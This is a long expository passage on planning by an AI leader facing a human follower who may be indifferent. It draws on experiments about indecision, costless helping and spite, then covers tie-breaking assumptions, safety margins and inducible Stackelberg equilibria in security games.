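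In *Revealed Incomplete Preferences under Uncertainty* (Cettolin and Riedl, 2015), participants could win €15 by drawing a ball of their chosen colour from one of two urns. Over 21 decisions, the chance of winning from the first urn fell from 100% to zero in steps of 5 percentage points, while the second urn always held the same unknown mixture of balls. Each time, participants could pick an urn or say they were indifferent, in which case a random device chose for them. Someone who can rank the urns should be indifferent at most once, because the next step makes one urn better than the other.

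Of the 35 participants in the main analysis, 48 per cent used the indifference option at least twice. When the researchers replaced the unknown urn with a certain €7.50, 90 per cent of a new group used the option at most once. Small differences therefore decided the choice for most people when they knew the odds, but not when they didn't. In a third experiment, a higher prize for the unknown urn shifted the range of odds over which participants were undecided towards better odds in the known urn, as expected if their preferences were incomplete.

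Another test of whether people are indifferent is to offer them a delay. An indifferent person has no reason to pay for more time, since neither option will turn out to be wrong. Danan and Ziegelmeyer (2006, *Are preferences complete?*) let people postpone choices between lotteries at a small cost, and enough people did so that they concluded preferences were significantly incomplete. Cettolin and Riedl object that this conclusion needs an extra assumption linking indecision to a wish for flexibility. A person might also pay to wait because they expect their tastes to change or hope to learn something.

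### People who switch on purpose

Repeating the question seems the simplest test, and it was the main method in Agranov and Ortoleva (2015), *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*. They asked 80 students to choose between pairs of lotteries and paid them for one randomly selected decision, so that nobody could gain by spreading their bets over several rounds. When the same question came back after a gap, 90 per cent of the students changed their answer at least once. The students were then told that each question would be asked three times in a row, and 71 per cent still gave different answers to the same question.

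The students changed their answers almost exclusively when neither lottery was clearly better. In one such question, the first lottery paid 38 tokens with probability three quarters and 77 otherwise, and the second paid 16 or 94 with equal probability. When the researchers asked this question three times in a row, 48 per cent of the students changed their answer, although the second lottery paid 7.25 tokens more on average. In another question, where both lotteries paid the same on average, only 38 per cent changed their answer.

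Agranov and Ortoleva conclude that indifference cannot explain why people change their answers, because it should be rare and should occur only when the lotteries are worth almost the same. An indifferent person also would not pay for a random choice, yet 29 per cent of the students paid a token at least once for the computer to flip a coin. In a final questionnaire, 79 per cent of the students who had changed their answers during the announced repetitions said they had done so on purpose, often to hedge. In a follow-up experiment with stakes ten times as high, half of the people still changed their answers.

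Later work supports the finding but no single explanation for it. Manghi, Di Cagno and Coricelli (2025), in *Beyond Noise*, replicated the switching and linked it to conflicts between striking features of the lotteries, such as the chances of the best and worst outcomes, rather than to the difficulty of the task. Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill (2025), in *Difficult Decisions*, had people bet on which of two shapes was larger and let them split their bets. Many people behaved as if they had exact beliefs. Others behaved in ways that even very general models of complete preferences rule out, so the researchers count indecision as a source of randomising alongside indifference and hedging. Adeney, in *Motivating Mixtures*, tested rival explanations and found that incomplete preferences explained only a small part of the randomising.

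If a worker alternates between A and B, that does not prove to an AI watching them that the two are tied. The method by Balakrishnan, Ok and Ortoleva treats frequently picked options as equally good, so it would classify many of these students as indifferent. That might be harmless for predicting the next pick, but it could badly mislead an AI about how much extra help would settle the worker's choice.

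### What a designer can use

The experiments leave the width of a near-tie very uncertain. In Cettolin and Riedl's comparison with a certain payment, most people's undecided range covered at most one step, so it was less than 10 percentage points wide, or less than 0.05 on either side of its middle on a payoff scale from 0 to 1. Agranov and Ortoleva (2022), in *Revealed Preferences for Randomization*, describe another of their experiments, in which people could set the probability of receiving each option. When the options were a certain sum and an even chance of $20 or nothing, people on average wanted to randomise for every sum between $5.30 and $12, which is about 0.17 on either side of the middle on the same scale.

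The worker's payoffs run from 0 to 3, so these figures would correspond to a $\delta$ of about 0.15 or 0.5. The near-tie would then run from 0.37 to 0.43 by the narrow estimate and from 0.30 to 0.50 by the wide one. Some of the difference probably comes from how researchers asked the question. In another researcher's study, mentioned by Agranov and Ortoleva, people could say they were not sure what to choose and did so less than 10 per cent of the time. A designer should treat figures from lotteries as a starting point for $\delta$ and find the actual range by varying the help.

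Position does little to predict which of the two stations the worker will pick, because two options have no middle. The nearest evidence is from the Japanese supermarkets, where 54 per cent of 1,358 picks from two-row displays came from the right. If this applied to the worker, the expected output at $x=0.4$ would be about 4.5 with A on the right and 3.9 with A on the left, compared with 4.2 if both picks were equally likely. That shift of about 0.3 is small next to the difference of 6.8 in output between the worker's two possible picks.

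Position and labels can matter much more when there are more options, but probabilities measured in one task are unreliable in another. Wolff predicted play in three kinds of game by combining the share of bets on each option with some purely random play. The typical error was about 8.1 percentage points per option, compared with about 8.4 when assuming equal chances. This improvement is so small that, without data from a similar task, equal chances are a reasonable first guess for the average person.

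The average rate at which a group picks an option can be wrong for every individual in it. If half of all workers always go to A and half always go to B, the average rate for A is 50 per cent, but no worker goes to A half the time. In experiments by Agranov and Ortoleva, people answered the same question 20 times. Some mixed their answers in every kind of task, while others always gave the same answer. An AI that helps one person for months should therefore give that person's own record more weight than a published average.

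The effects a designer can most reasonably use depend on the physical arrangement. If people reach for identical parts with one hand, they are likely to favour that side, perhaps strongly. If they read options from a list, they may pick the first and last slightly more often. In many cases the AI or its designer controls the arrangement, including the order of the list and whether the worker is instructed on screen to "choose" a station or just to go to one. The probabilities $\pi(y\mid x)$ therefore depend on the display as well as the schedule, and a designer who changes the display needs to measure them again.

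## Whether indifferent people help or harm the other party

A shopper's choice among four identical pairs of stockings has little effect on anyone else, but at the two stations, the worker's choice at $x=0.4$ decides most of the day's output. The optimistic assumption is that the worker always picks A, and the pessimistic one is that the worker always picks B, as if people with nothing at stake were either reliably kind or reliably spiteful.

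Economists have run many experiments in which one person decides how much money another receives, while the decider's own payment stays the same or nearly the same. The purpose is usually to find out whether people care about equality or about total income. Most people help, but a sizeable minority do not, and the split depends on who would end up ahead, what the other party did first and who is watching.

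### Raising someone else's payment for free

In *Understanding Social Preferences with Simple Tests* (2002), Charness and Rabin ran 29 short games with 467 participants in Barcelona and Berkeley. In one of the Berkeley games, player B chose whether player A received 400 or 750 units. B received 400 units, worth $4, either way. Of the 26 participants, 69 per cent gave A 750 units, although this left them with much less than A. The other 31 per cent gave A 400.

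Charness and Rabin also report an experiment by Charness and Brit Grosskopf in which each of 108 people received 600 and could set another person's payment anywhere from 300 to 1,200. Seventy-four per cent chose the full 1,200, 7 per cent chose another amount above 600, 10 per cent chose exactly 600, and 8 per cent chose less. This tests the optimistic assumption almost directly, and the assumption holds for about three people in four.

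The same two researchers also separated envy from plain ill will. When their own payment was 600, about a third of people chose 600 rather than 900 for the other person, but only about 11 per cent chose 400 rather than 600. Envy can explain why some people kept the other person from getting more than they did, but not why some kept the other person from being paid the same.

Engelmann and Strobel, in *Inequality Aversion, Efficiency, and Maximin Preferences in Simple Distribution Experiments* (2004), had students divide money among three people. In the game that best isolates costless helping, the chooser got 8 German marks whatever they did. The other two people got 16 and 5, or 13 and 3, or 10 and 1. Of 30 students, 21 chose the division that was best for both of the others, eight chose the middle one and one chose the worst. In a version where the most generous division gave the chooser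 7 marks and the least generous gave them 9, 77 per cent still chose the most generous.

These students did not know which of the three roles they would get, which might have made them kinder. When Engelmann and Strobel repeated two of their other games with roles fixed in advance, the share choosing the highest total fell by about a sixth, which was not statistically significant. Fehr, Naef and Schmidt (2004), in *The Role of Equality and Efficiency in Social Preferences*, objected that the result relied on students of economics and business, who may care unusually much about total income. This could well have inflated the 70 per cent, but Charness and Rabin's participants in Berkeley studied a broad range of subjects, and almost the same share of them helped.

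Even helpful people do not always maximise the total. In another of Engelmann and Strobel's games, the chooser was the richest of the three, with 12 marks. Fifty-three per cent of choosers gave the poorest person 4 marks instead of 2, although this cost the third person 6 marks. A worker who wants to be useful might likewise pick the station that helps a struggling colleague, even if the plant produces less.

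### Kind and unkind first moves

A leader always moves first, so the follower may judge the leader's commitment as well as respond to it. Charness and Rabin tested this by giving A a first move in some games. A could take a fixed pair of payments or let B choose. B had to decide before learning whether A had handed over the choice. Each pair of payments below lists A's first.

| What A gave up to let B choose | B's options | Share of Bs choosing more for A |
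|---|---|---|
| A had no move | 400, 400 or 750, 400 | 69% |
| 750, 0 | 400, 400 or 750, 400 | 94% |
| 550, 550 | 400, 400 or 750, 400 | 67% |
| 100, 1000 | 75, 125 or 125, 125 | 66% |
| 450, 900 | 200, 400 or 400, 400 | 65% |
| A had no move | 400, 400 or 750, 375 | 48% in Barcelona, 50% in Berkeley |
| 550, 550 | 400, 400 or 750, 375 | 7% in Barcelona, 18% in Berkeley |

A's kindness made a large difference to B's choice when that choice did not affect B's own payoff. After A had given up a certain 750 that would have left B with nothing, only two of 36 participants refused to let A get ahead. This comes from one game in one session, but Charness and Rabin consider it their most suggestive result. They argue that the game resembles ordinary employment, where an employer makes an offer and the employees later have many opportunities to raise or lower the employer's profit at little sacrifice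 to themselves.

A's unkindness made little difference when B could help for free. In one game, A gave up an outcome worth 900 to B, even though A could only lose by doing so, and 65 per cent of Bs still gave A the higher payment. When helping cost B 25 units, about half of Bs paid to help an A who had done nothing, but very few paid to help an A who had turned down an even split. So a leader who annoys the follower may lose little at an exact tie, but a lot at a near-tie where the follower slightly prefers the response the leader does not want.

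People punished more readily when doing so also rewarded someone else. In two three-player games, player A turned down 800 for each player and let player C decide whether A or B got 1,200, with the other getting only 100 or 200. C received 400 either way, and gave A the small payment 83 per cent of the time.

Charness and Rabin summarise such choices with a weighted sum of the two payoffs. In the notation used here, the follower acts as if maximising

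$$(1-w)\,F(x,y)+w\,L(x,y)$$

where $w$ is the weight the follower puts on the leader's payoff. At a tie, $F$ is the same for every tied action, so only the sign of $w$ matters. A follower with $w=0.001$ helps as reliably as one with $w=0.4$, and a follower with $w=-0.001$ does as much harm as a bitter enemy. At a near-tie, the size matters too. Giving up 25 to raise A's payment by 350 is worthwhile only if $w$ is above $25/375$, or about 0.07.

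Across all their two-player games, Charness and Rabin estimated an average weight of about 0.42 when B was ahead of A and 0.02, indistinguishable from zero, when B was behind. The weight fell by about 0.11 if A had behaved selfishly. People varied widely around these averages, but the estimates help to explain why neither extreme assumption fits. A follower who expects the leader to come out ahead often has a weight close to $w=0$, so a small grievance or kindness can change its sign.

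### Destroying money for nothing

Abbink and Sadrieh (2008) looked for harm rather than help in *The Pleasure of Being Nasty*. They had 40 students earn money by rating magazine advertisements. After each round, each student could destroy up to 80 cents of a partner's earnings, at no cost and for no gain. Students destroyed money in 8.5 per cent of decisions when the partner could see exactly what had happened. The rate rose to 39.4 per cent in a second version, where a random draw also destroyed some of the money and the partner usually couldn't tell who was responsible.

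The 8.5 per cent does not measure kindness, because the pairs stayed together for eight or ten rounds and a student who destroyed money openly could expect the partner to retaliate. Destruction jumped in the last round, when retaliation was no longer possible. Abbink and Herrmann (2009), in *The Moral Costs of Nastiness*, removed the threat of retaliation by having people play only once, and charged them one unit for every five they destroyed. Jeon and Mago (2026), in their review of such experiments, *The Dark Side of Human Decision-Making*, report that 25.8 per cent of people still destroyed money when chance might have destroyed it anyway, and 10 per cent did so in the open.

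In both experiments, though, each person could also be harmed. Among people who destroyed money in Abbink and Herrmann's game, 56 per cent in the hidden version and 86 per cent in the open version expected the other person to do the same. Some of what looks like spite is therefore retaliation for harm that people expect. Jeon and Mago describe a game by Simunovic and colleagues in which about half of people struck first when either side could strike, but only 4 per cent did when the other side was defenceless.

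One-sided games are the better guide to a Stackelberg follower. Once the leader has committed, the follower has no attack to pre-empt, at least if they will not meet again. Jeon and Mago report four one-sided experiments, in which zero, 4, 11 and 15.5 per cent of participants did harm. The 11 per cent comes from an online experiment by Chowdhury and colleagues with more than 400 Americans, where destruction was free and participants knew nothing about the person they could harm. In Charness and Grosskopf's experiment, 11 per cent also refused to let someone draw level with them. So perhaps one person in ten does harm for its own sake when neither envy nor fear is a motive.

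Even that may be too high, because if an experiment offers only one thing to do, some participants may destroy money just to do something. Karakostas, Tran and Zizzo (2025), in *Experimental insights on antisocial behavior*, accept that this could affect the simplest designs, although one experiment that tried to control for it still found destruction. They combined 95 studies with 24,086 participants and found that people destroyed money in about 29 per cent of opportunities on average, ranging from 14 per cent in games about cooperation to 60 per cent in games built around feuds. The rate also rose when people had to say in advance what they would do in each situation, as they did in Charness and Rabin's games with a first move.

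### Envy, fairness and being seen

People also often harm others who they think have money they do not deserve. In *Are People Willing to Pay to Reduce Others' Incomes?*, Zizzo and Oswald (2001) put people in groups of four and let them gamble for money. Two in each group received larger stakes and a bonus because their surnames came first in the alphabet. The favoured pair ended up with about £11 each on average and the others with about £6. Everyone could then pay to destroy the others' money, at a price between 2 and 25 per cent of the amount destroyed.

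In the main sessions, 62.5 per cent of participants paid to destroy other players' earnings, and the average participant lost nearly half of their earnings. Poorer players mainly targeted unearned bonuses rather than gambling winnings. Price had no clear effect on whether people destroyed anything, so at the lowest price many of them effectively faced a near-tie and chose to harm the other party. But fear also played a part. One favoured player wrote that they had "fried them first" because they expected the others to attack.

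Karakostas and colleagues found that people destroyed money less often when everyone had received their income by a fair procedure. In games like those of Abbink and Sadrieh and of Zizzo and Oswald, the difference was about nine percentage points. The evidence on the effect of inequality itself was much less consistent. Across all 95 studies, people who had less through bad luck did not destroy money more often than people who had the same amount as others. How the other party got an advantage may matter more than its size.

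Information about the other person also has mixed effects. When Chowdhury and colleagues told people the other person's income, inequality led to more destruction, mainly among Republicans. Revealing political affiliation increased destruction among supporters of both parties, more strongly among Democrats. A follower has to know the leader's payoff to help on purpose, but knowing it can also give the follower a reason to harm the leader.

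Karakostas and colleagues estimate that people destroyed money about 15 percentage points less often when other participants could observe them, although the evidence for this is fairly weak. They found no reduction when only the victim could see. This suggests that the low rate of destruction in Abbink and Sadrieh's open version was due more to the threat of retaliation than to shame.

In *Nastiness in Groups*, Bauer, Cahlíková and colleagues found that people do more harm when they decide in a group than alone. According to Jeon and Mago, the rate of harm rose from roughly 4 to 13 per cent in experiments with more than 10,000 people, because nobody could trace the harm to an individual. It fell again when group members had to justify themselves to each other.

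### From the games to a plan

In Charness and Rabin's games, an experimenter wrote every payoff on a blackboard before anyone chose, but the worker at the two stations may know only that help is equally valuable to them at A and at B. If they do not know or notice that output is 7.6 in one case and 0.8 in the other, they cannot favour the AI or work against it on purpose. Their choice then depends on things like position and habit, and the experiments on generosity do not apply to it.

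If the worker does know, the experiments give a rough idea of what to expect. Output at $x=0.4$ averages $0.8+6.8p$, where $p$ is the probability that the worker goes to A:

| Comparable result | $p$ | Expected output |
|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 0.50 | 4.2 |
| Free help for someone who will be ahead | 0.69 | 5.5 |
| One-sided choice with no envy or fear | 0.89 | 6.9 |
| Free help after a kind first move | 0.94 | 7.2 |

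The AI could therefore gain a good deal by telling the worker which station needs them, if the worker has no reason to resent the result. But even with the most generous figure, output is slightly below the 7.3 that the AI gets at $x=0.45$, where the worker prefers A by 0.25 and needs no goodwill to choose it. The figures are also averages and may be wrong for any one worker.

A worker may well not see the schedule $x=0.4$ as a kind first move. The worker's payoff from the better station is the larger of $3x$ and $2(1-x)$, which is lowest at $x=0.4$. The AI's best schedule under the optimistic assumption is therefore the worst one for the worker, who gets 1.2 instead of the 3 they would get with a helper at station A all day. An AI that gives the least help it can and then relies on the worker's goodwill seems closer to the player A who turned down an even split than to the player A who gave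 up 750.

A tie also makes it easier for people to hide deliberate harm. If the stations are equally good for the worker, nobody can tell from a single trip to B whether the worker went there out of spite, out of habit or by chance. This resembles the hidden versions of the destruction games, where harm was more common. A record of many days would show a pattern, but not the motive.

If a worker consistently cares about output, the tie moves away from $x=0.4$. Goodwill lowers it, as an earlier example showed, and ill will raises it. With a weight of $-0.01$ on output, the worker goes to B until $x$ passes about 0.413, and with a weight of $-0.05$, until $x$ passes about 0.463. If an AI set $x=0.45$, the second worker would go to B every day. Most workers have less reason to want the leader to do badly than an attacker in a security game does, but when the alternatives are this close, even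 a small dislike can change which one a worker chooses.

### When the leader is a machine

In all of these games, the other party was a person who kept the money. An AI helper keeps nothing, so a worker who wants to be generous has to consider who benefits from the output. Charness and Rabin's estimates suggest little goodwill toward a company that earns far more than the worker, since people who had less than the other party put almost no weight on that party's payoff. The same estimates suggest much more goodwill if the output goes to colleagues who are worse off than the worker.

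The results on reciprocity are harder to apply to an AI. B was this generous to an A who had given up a certain $5 or so in the hope that B would be decent. An AI gives up nothing comparable when it offers a helpful schedule, and the worker may feel no debt to it, so it would be unwise to assume that the 94 per cent figure holds for a considerate AI. A stingy schedule may still annoy the worker, who can blame the manager or the company that set the AI's objective.

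A designer can measure this directly with a version of Charness and Rabin's choice. Workers would receive the same pay either way and decide whether the real beneficiary gets more or less. Some would be told that a colleague had arranged the choice, and others that an AI had. Comparing these groups would show whether people treat the AI differently, and comparing beneficiaries would show whether they care more about who gets the money than about who arranged the choice.

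## Assuming the favourable response and securing it with a margin

In the experiments on free help, most people did what was best for the other party, but a sizeable minority did not. Most software that plans around a follower assumes, largely for mathematical reasons, that an indifferent follower will always do what is best for the leader. The usual defence is that the leader doesn't have to rely on goodwill, because a slight change to its commitment can make the follower strictly prefer the response the leader wants.

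### Why the favourable response became the default

Under the optimistic assumption, a best plan always exists. At the two stations, A is a best response for every $x$ from 0.4 to 1, including 0.4 itself, where output is highest. A pessimistic AI has to leave out 0.4. It can count on 7.594 at $x=0.401$ and 7.5994 at $x=0.4001$, but a schedule closer to 0.4 is always slightly better. Guo and colleagues give this as the main reason why research on security games adopted the optimistic assumption. *Stackelberg Games with Convex Risk Measures* (Sinha, 2026) proves that an optimistic solution also exists when the players dislike risk, while a pessimistic one may not.

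The optimistic solution is also easy to compute. Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm showed in 2006 that the standard method needs only one linear program for each follower action. A linear program maximises a weighted sum subject to limits on other weighted sums, and standard software solves even large ones quickly. The example with two stations takes two programs, one for each place the worker might go. If the worker had a third option that was never a best response, its program would have no solution and the AI would skip it. Longer tasks can still require too many programs. A person who makes ten yes-or-no choices has 1,024 possible plans, before counting plans that depend on what the AI does along the way.

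*Computing the Strategy to Commit to in Polymatrix Games* (2018) describes the optimistic computation as conceptually simple and the pessimistic one as "much more involved". Both are fast when there is a single follower. The paper also warns that wrongly assuming a favourable follower can reduce the leader's utility by an arbitrarily large amount.

### Treating the person as a variable

Conitzer and Korzhyk merge the separate programs into one. Instead of fixing the worker's station in advance, the merged program chooses a share for every combination of helper and worker. Write $p_{BA}$ for the share with the helper at B and the worker at A, and similarly for the others. The AI then maximises

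$$4p_{AA}+10p_{BA}+2p_{AB}$$

subject to $3p_{AA}\ge 2p_{BA}$ and $2p_{BB}\ge 3p_{AB}$, with the four shares adding up to 1. The first constraint means that a worker told to go to A has no reason to prefer B, and the second means the reverse. The solution is $p_{AA}=0.4$ and $p_{BA}=0.6$, which is the same plan as before. Conitzer and Korzhyk prove that there is always a solution of this kind, in which the follower takes a single action. On most types of random game with 50 actions per player, the merged program was also considerably faster.

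In this version, the optimisation also chooses the worker's station. The constraints allow only the worker's best responses, but when two are tied, the software picks the one that gives the AI the higher score.

Practical planners often have this form. In *Game-Theoretic Malware Detection* (MacQueen and Wright, 2020), a company randomly chooses which detection tools to run, and an attacker chooses a vulnerability to exploit. The company's program has a yes-or-no variable for each vulnerability, marking the one the attacker picks. MacQueen and Wright admit that an attacker who breaks ties in the company's favour may seem implausible, but argue that the assumption is "essentially without loss of generality" because the company can remove the tie while giving up almost nothing.

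Robot planners sometimes go further and leave out the person's own preferences. *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action* (Dragan, 2017) describes a model in which the robot and the person have the same reward. The robot computes the best joint plan and carries out its part. Dragan compares this to treating the person as extra joints that the robot can move. If several joint plans are equally good, the robot in effect assumes that the person will follow the one it happened to compute.

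Dragan reports that people inevitably depart from such a plan, often at the first step. In an online study, 234 people each worked with a simulated robot to visit a set of points as quickly as possible. One version of the robot kept to its original plan, and another computed a new joint plan each time the person reached a point. Teams with the replanning robot finished significantly faster. Replanning is therefore a good remedy when a wrong guess does little harm and the next decision comes soon.

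Replanning helps less at the two stations, where the worker's pick lasts all day. If the worker goes to B, the AI can move the helper to A, but this raises output only from 0.8 to 2. Replanning also undermines the commitment. Once the worker is at A, output is highest with the helper at B all day, which leaves the worker with no help. A worker who expects the AI to do this has no reason to believe the schedule.

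A simpler accident can happen when a programmer predicts the person's response with a function that returns the highest-valued option. If two options tie, such functions commonly return the first one listed, so the AI's forecast at $x=0.4$ could be 7.6 or 0.8 depending on the order of A and B. Rounding errors can also decide the tie.

### A slight change of plan

MacQueen and Wright's defence rests on the result by von Stengel and Zamir that the optimistic and pessimistic values are equal in almost all games. In the wording of Bulinski and colleagues, for any small loss $\varepsilon$ the leader can find a commitment $x_\varepsilon$ such that

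$$L(x_\varepsilon,y)\ \ge\ \text{optimistic value}-\varepsilon\quad\text{for every } y\in BR(x_\varepsilon)$$

The leader gets almost the full optimistic payoff however the follower breaks any ties that remain.

The argument works by mixing two commitments. Let $x^*$ be the optimistic commitment and $y$ the response the leader wants. Suppose there is another commitment $z$, however bad for the leader, against which $y$ beats every other action by at least $M > 0$. The leader follows $z$ for a small share $\alpha$ of the time and $x^*$ for the rest. The follower's payoff from each action is the weighted average of its payoffs under $z$ and $x^*$. Since $y$ was already at least as good as any other action under $x^*$, the follower now prefers it by at least $\alpha M$. Compared with getting $y$ under $x^*$, the leader loses $\alpha\,(L(x^*,y)-L(z,y))$. This loss approaches zero as $\alpha$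 does, but the follower strictly prefers $y$ for every positive $\alpha$.

At the two stations, $z$ can be the schedule that keeps the helper at A all day, which makes the worker prefer A by 3 and lowers output from 7.6 to 4. Each unit of margin therefore costs $3.6/3=1.2$ units of output. In terms of the schedule, setting $x=0.4+m$ gives the worker a margin of $5m$ and costs the AI $6m$:

| Share of time at A | Worker's margin | Output if the worker goes to A | Chance of A at $x=0.4$ that would give the same output |
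|---|---|---|---|
| 0.401 | 0.005 | 7.594 | 99.9% |
| 0.42 | 0.10 | 7.48 | 98.2% |
| 0.43 | 0.15 | 7.42 | 97.4% |
| 0.45 | 0.25 | 7.30 | 95.6% |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 7.00 | 91.2% |
| 0.60 | 1.00 | 6.40 | 82.4% |

The last column shows how sure the AI must be that an indifferent worker will go to A before it should do without a margin. If a margin of 0.1 is enough to settle the worker's choice, the AI should stay at exactly 0.4 only if it is more than 98 per cent sure. None of the experiments on generosity found people that reliable. The margin also benefits the worker, who gets 1.26 at $x=0.42$ rather than 1.2 at $x=0.4$.

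To build in a margin of $\delta$, a designer can change one constraint in the linear program:

$$F(x,y)\ \ge\ F(x,y')+\delta\quad\text{for every other } y'$$

The program is still linear and no harder to solve. With $\delta=0.1$, the worker's constraint becomes $3x\ge 2(1-x)+0.1$, and the optimal $x$ rises from 0.40 to 0.42. If $\delta$ is above 3, the program has no solution, because even a full day of help makes A better than B by only 3.

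Read literally, the von Stengel–Zamir result implies that the margin should be as small as possible, since every reduction in $m$ raises output. But Bulinski and colleagues warn that a leader who moves only a tiny distance from an unstable optimum is still exposed to followers who make small sacrifices, perhaps by accident. At $x=0.401$, a worker who goes to B gives up 0.005, and the AI loses nearly 6.8. The right margin depends on how large a difference people notice and act on, which the theorem does not address.

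### What margins cost in larger games

Gan, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games*, measured how much a leader loses by using margins in randomly generated games. The leader has to learn the follower's payoffs, and the follower may mislead the leader by acting like a follower with different payoffs. The leader commits to a menu of policies, one for each type of follower it might face.

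If an AI gives people as little help as they will accept, they have an incentive to understate how much they value it. When help at A is worth 3 to a worker who acts as if it were worth 2.5, the apparent tie moves from 0.4 to about 0.444. An optimising AI would then give the worker more help, raising the worker's true payoff from 1.2 to 1.33.

In the basic simulations, there were five follower types, ten leader actions and five follower actions, and the payoffs put the two sides partly in conflict. The researchers first computed the leader's best menu under the optimistic assumption. They then required every follower to prefer both the intended action and the intended choice of which type to act as by at least a set margin. The follower's payoffs lay between −1 and 1, and each result is an average of 100 runs.

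| Required margin | Leader's payoff as a share of the optimistic value |
|---|---|
| 0.001 or less | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.97 |
| 0.1 | 0.63 |

In the random games, a margin of 0.01, or half a per cent of the follower's payoff range, reduced the leader's payoff by 3 per cent, and a margin ten times as large reduced it by 37 per cent. Margins in the same proportion to the worker's range would be 0.015 and 0.15, and would reduce the AI's output by only about 0.2 and 2.4 per cent. The loss is smaller with the two stations probably because the worker has just one alternative to A and the AI knows the worker's payoffs. The leader in the random games had to rule out four other actions for each type, as well as several possible disguises.

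Gan and colleagues regard 0.1 as far larger than anyone would use in practice. That is reasonable if the only aim is to break exact ties, but less so for a leader facing real people. The experiments with lotteries suggested that near-ties might extend 0.05 to 0.17 either side of the middle of a scale from 0 to 1, which corresponds to payoff differences of at least 0.1 on the scale from −1 to 1. A designer should therefore calculate how much payoff a margin would give up in the actual task. The loss may be close to zero, as at the two stations, or it may be a large part of what the leader gained by committing.

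A leader may also want to make a small change to secure the *less* favourable of two tied responses. In one of the paper's examples, a ranger divides patrols between two areas without knowing which of two kinds of poacher is active. Against one kind, the best patrol is an even split, which leaves that poacher indifferent between the areas. The ranger gets 0 if he attacks the first area and −0.005 if he attacks the second. But if he is expected to attack the first, the other kind of poacher gains by imitating him. Nudging the indifferent poacher towards the second area lowers the ranger's payoff against him by 0.005 but makes the imitation unprofitable, which raises the ranger's overall average from 0 to 0.2475.

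### When no small change is enough

The mixing argument needs a commitment $z$ that makes the wanted response strictly best, and sometimes none exists. Conitzer and Korzhyk describe a game in which the manager of a wildlife refuge wants a lion to come into the open. The lion gets 1 if it avoids all humans and 0 if it meets one. The best plan in the paper sends the lion to whichever of two open places is empty, and the manager gets 1. But the lion can also always get 1 by hiding in a place that no human can enter, so no promise about where people will be can make coming into the open strictly better. If the lion hides, the manager gets 0.

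Guo and colleagues call a target inducible if some commitment makes it the attacker's only best response. They show that some targets may not be inducible when a defender has to use fixed patrols that each cover several targets. In their opening example, one guard protects four targets, and the optimistic solution would give the defender −1/3. If the guard could visit any target separately, the defender could secure this result by guarding the target it wants attacked slightly less and the others slightly more. With fixed patrols, every small change makes the attacker choose a different target, and the best the defender can secure near this plan is −2/3. A completely different plan secures almost −1/2.

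Another of their examples shows why this happens. One patrol covers targets 1, 2 and 3, and another covers target 4. The defender has one guard, who takes the three-target patrol with probability $x$.

| Target | Attacker's expected payoff | Defender's payoff at $x=0.5$ if this target is attacked |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1-2x$ | 0 |
| 2 | $2-4x$ | 50 |
| 3 | $3-6x$ | 0 |
| 4 | $12x-8$ | 13.5 |

At $x=0.5$, the attacker is indifferent between the first three targets, each worth 0, while target 4 is worth −2. The optimistic defender therefore expects an attack on target 2 and a payoff of 50. But target 2 is always worth exactly halfway between targets 1 and 3, so the attacker never strictly prefers it to both. The attacker strictly prefers target 3 if $x$ is slightly below 0.5 and target 1 if it is slightly above, and the defender gets about 0 in both cases. The defender can secure at most about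 8.8, by raising $x$ just above 9/14 so that the attacker switches to target 4.

The result in *Leadership games with convex strategy sets* (von Stengel and Zamir, 2010) covers almost all games, and the paper also analyses the exceptions. This example is an exception only because of target 2's exact value to the attacker. If target 2 were worth 0.01 less, it would never be a best response and the optimistic solution would no longer yield 50. If it were worth 0.01 more, it would be strictly best for $x$ between 0.495 and 0.505, but by at most 0.01. The theorem would then hold, though the defender would be relying on the attacker to notice that small a difference. So even when a response is inducible, a designer needs to know the largest margin available.

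The same thing can happen at the two stations. Suppose a manager reads that $x=0.4$ is enough to bring the worker to A, and promises station B the other 60 per cent of the helper's time. The AI now can't raise $x$ above 0.4. The optimistic program still returns $x=0.4$ and an output of 7.6, but any lower $x$ makes B strictly better for the worker, so the most output the AI can guarantee is 0.8. With a cap of 0.41, it could offer a margin of up to 0.05 and expect an output of 7.54. Guo and colleagues worry about a similar mistake in security planning, where an agency may use an overoptimistic forecast to decide how many guards to hire or patrol boats to buy.

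### Testing whether a response is inducible

Guo and colleagues provide a test that takes one more linear program per action. For a response $y$, the leader chooses $x$ and a number $u$ to solve

$$\max\ u\quad\text{subject to}\quad F(x,y)\ge F(x,y')+u\ \text{for every other } y'$$

The response is inducible if the largest margin the leader can create is above zero. For station A, that margin is 3 without a cap, 0.05 with a cap of 0.41, and zero with a cap of 0.4.

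They use the test to define a safer solution. The guarantee of a commitment is the best payoff the leader can secure by moving an arbitrarily small distance from it, if the follower breaks any remaining ties in the worst way:

$$G(x)=\limsup_{x'\to x}\ \min_{y\in BR(x')}L(x',y)$$

An inducible Stackelberg equilibrium is a commitment with the highest guarantee, and one always exists. To find it, the leader discards every response that fails the test and solves the usual programs for the rest. If two options are identical to the follower under every commitment, such as two equivalent workbenches, the method groups them and assumes the follower picks whichever is worse for the leader. Even with 400 targets, this solution took almost the same time to compute as the optimistic one. At the two stations without a cap, both solutions are $x=0.4$, so the AI still has to add a margin.

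The optimistic solution is also safe in one broad class of security games. Guo and colleagues prove that the optimistic plan is inducible if a guard on any patrol may skip any of its targets and the plan gives the expected target some protection. The defender can then skip that target slightly more often, which makes it more attractive to the attacker without changing the others. This fails if an air marshal has to stay on a series of connecting flights, or if a guard's presence protects everything nearby. It might also fail for MacQueen and Wright's company, because each detection tool catches many kinds of attack and the company can't switch off its protection against just one.

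In random games with 100 targets and one guard, only 15 to 30 per cent of targets were inducible. Guo and colleagues then tested ten kinds of larger game, with 400 to 800 targets, three or five guards and patrols covering 24 to 42 targets each. The optimistic solution's predicted payoff was higher than its guaranteed payoff in 18 to 38 per cent of games. In nine of the ten settings, another plan had a higher guarantee in 4 to 14 per cent of games. For the remaining setting, 26 per cent of plans are reported as inferior and only 18 per cent as overoptimistic. This must be an error, because every inferior plan is also overoptimistic. So the optimistic method usually picked the right plan but often overestimated the result. There is no general limit to the loss when it picks the wrong one. In one family of games with $n$ targets, the optimistic plan guarantees $1/(n-1)$ while another plan guarantees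 $1/2$.

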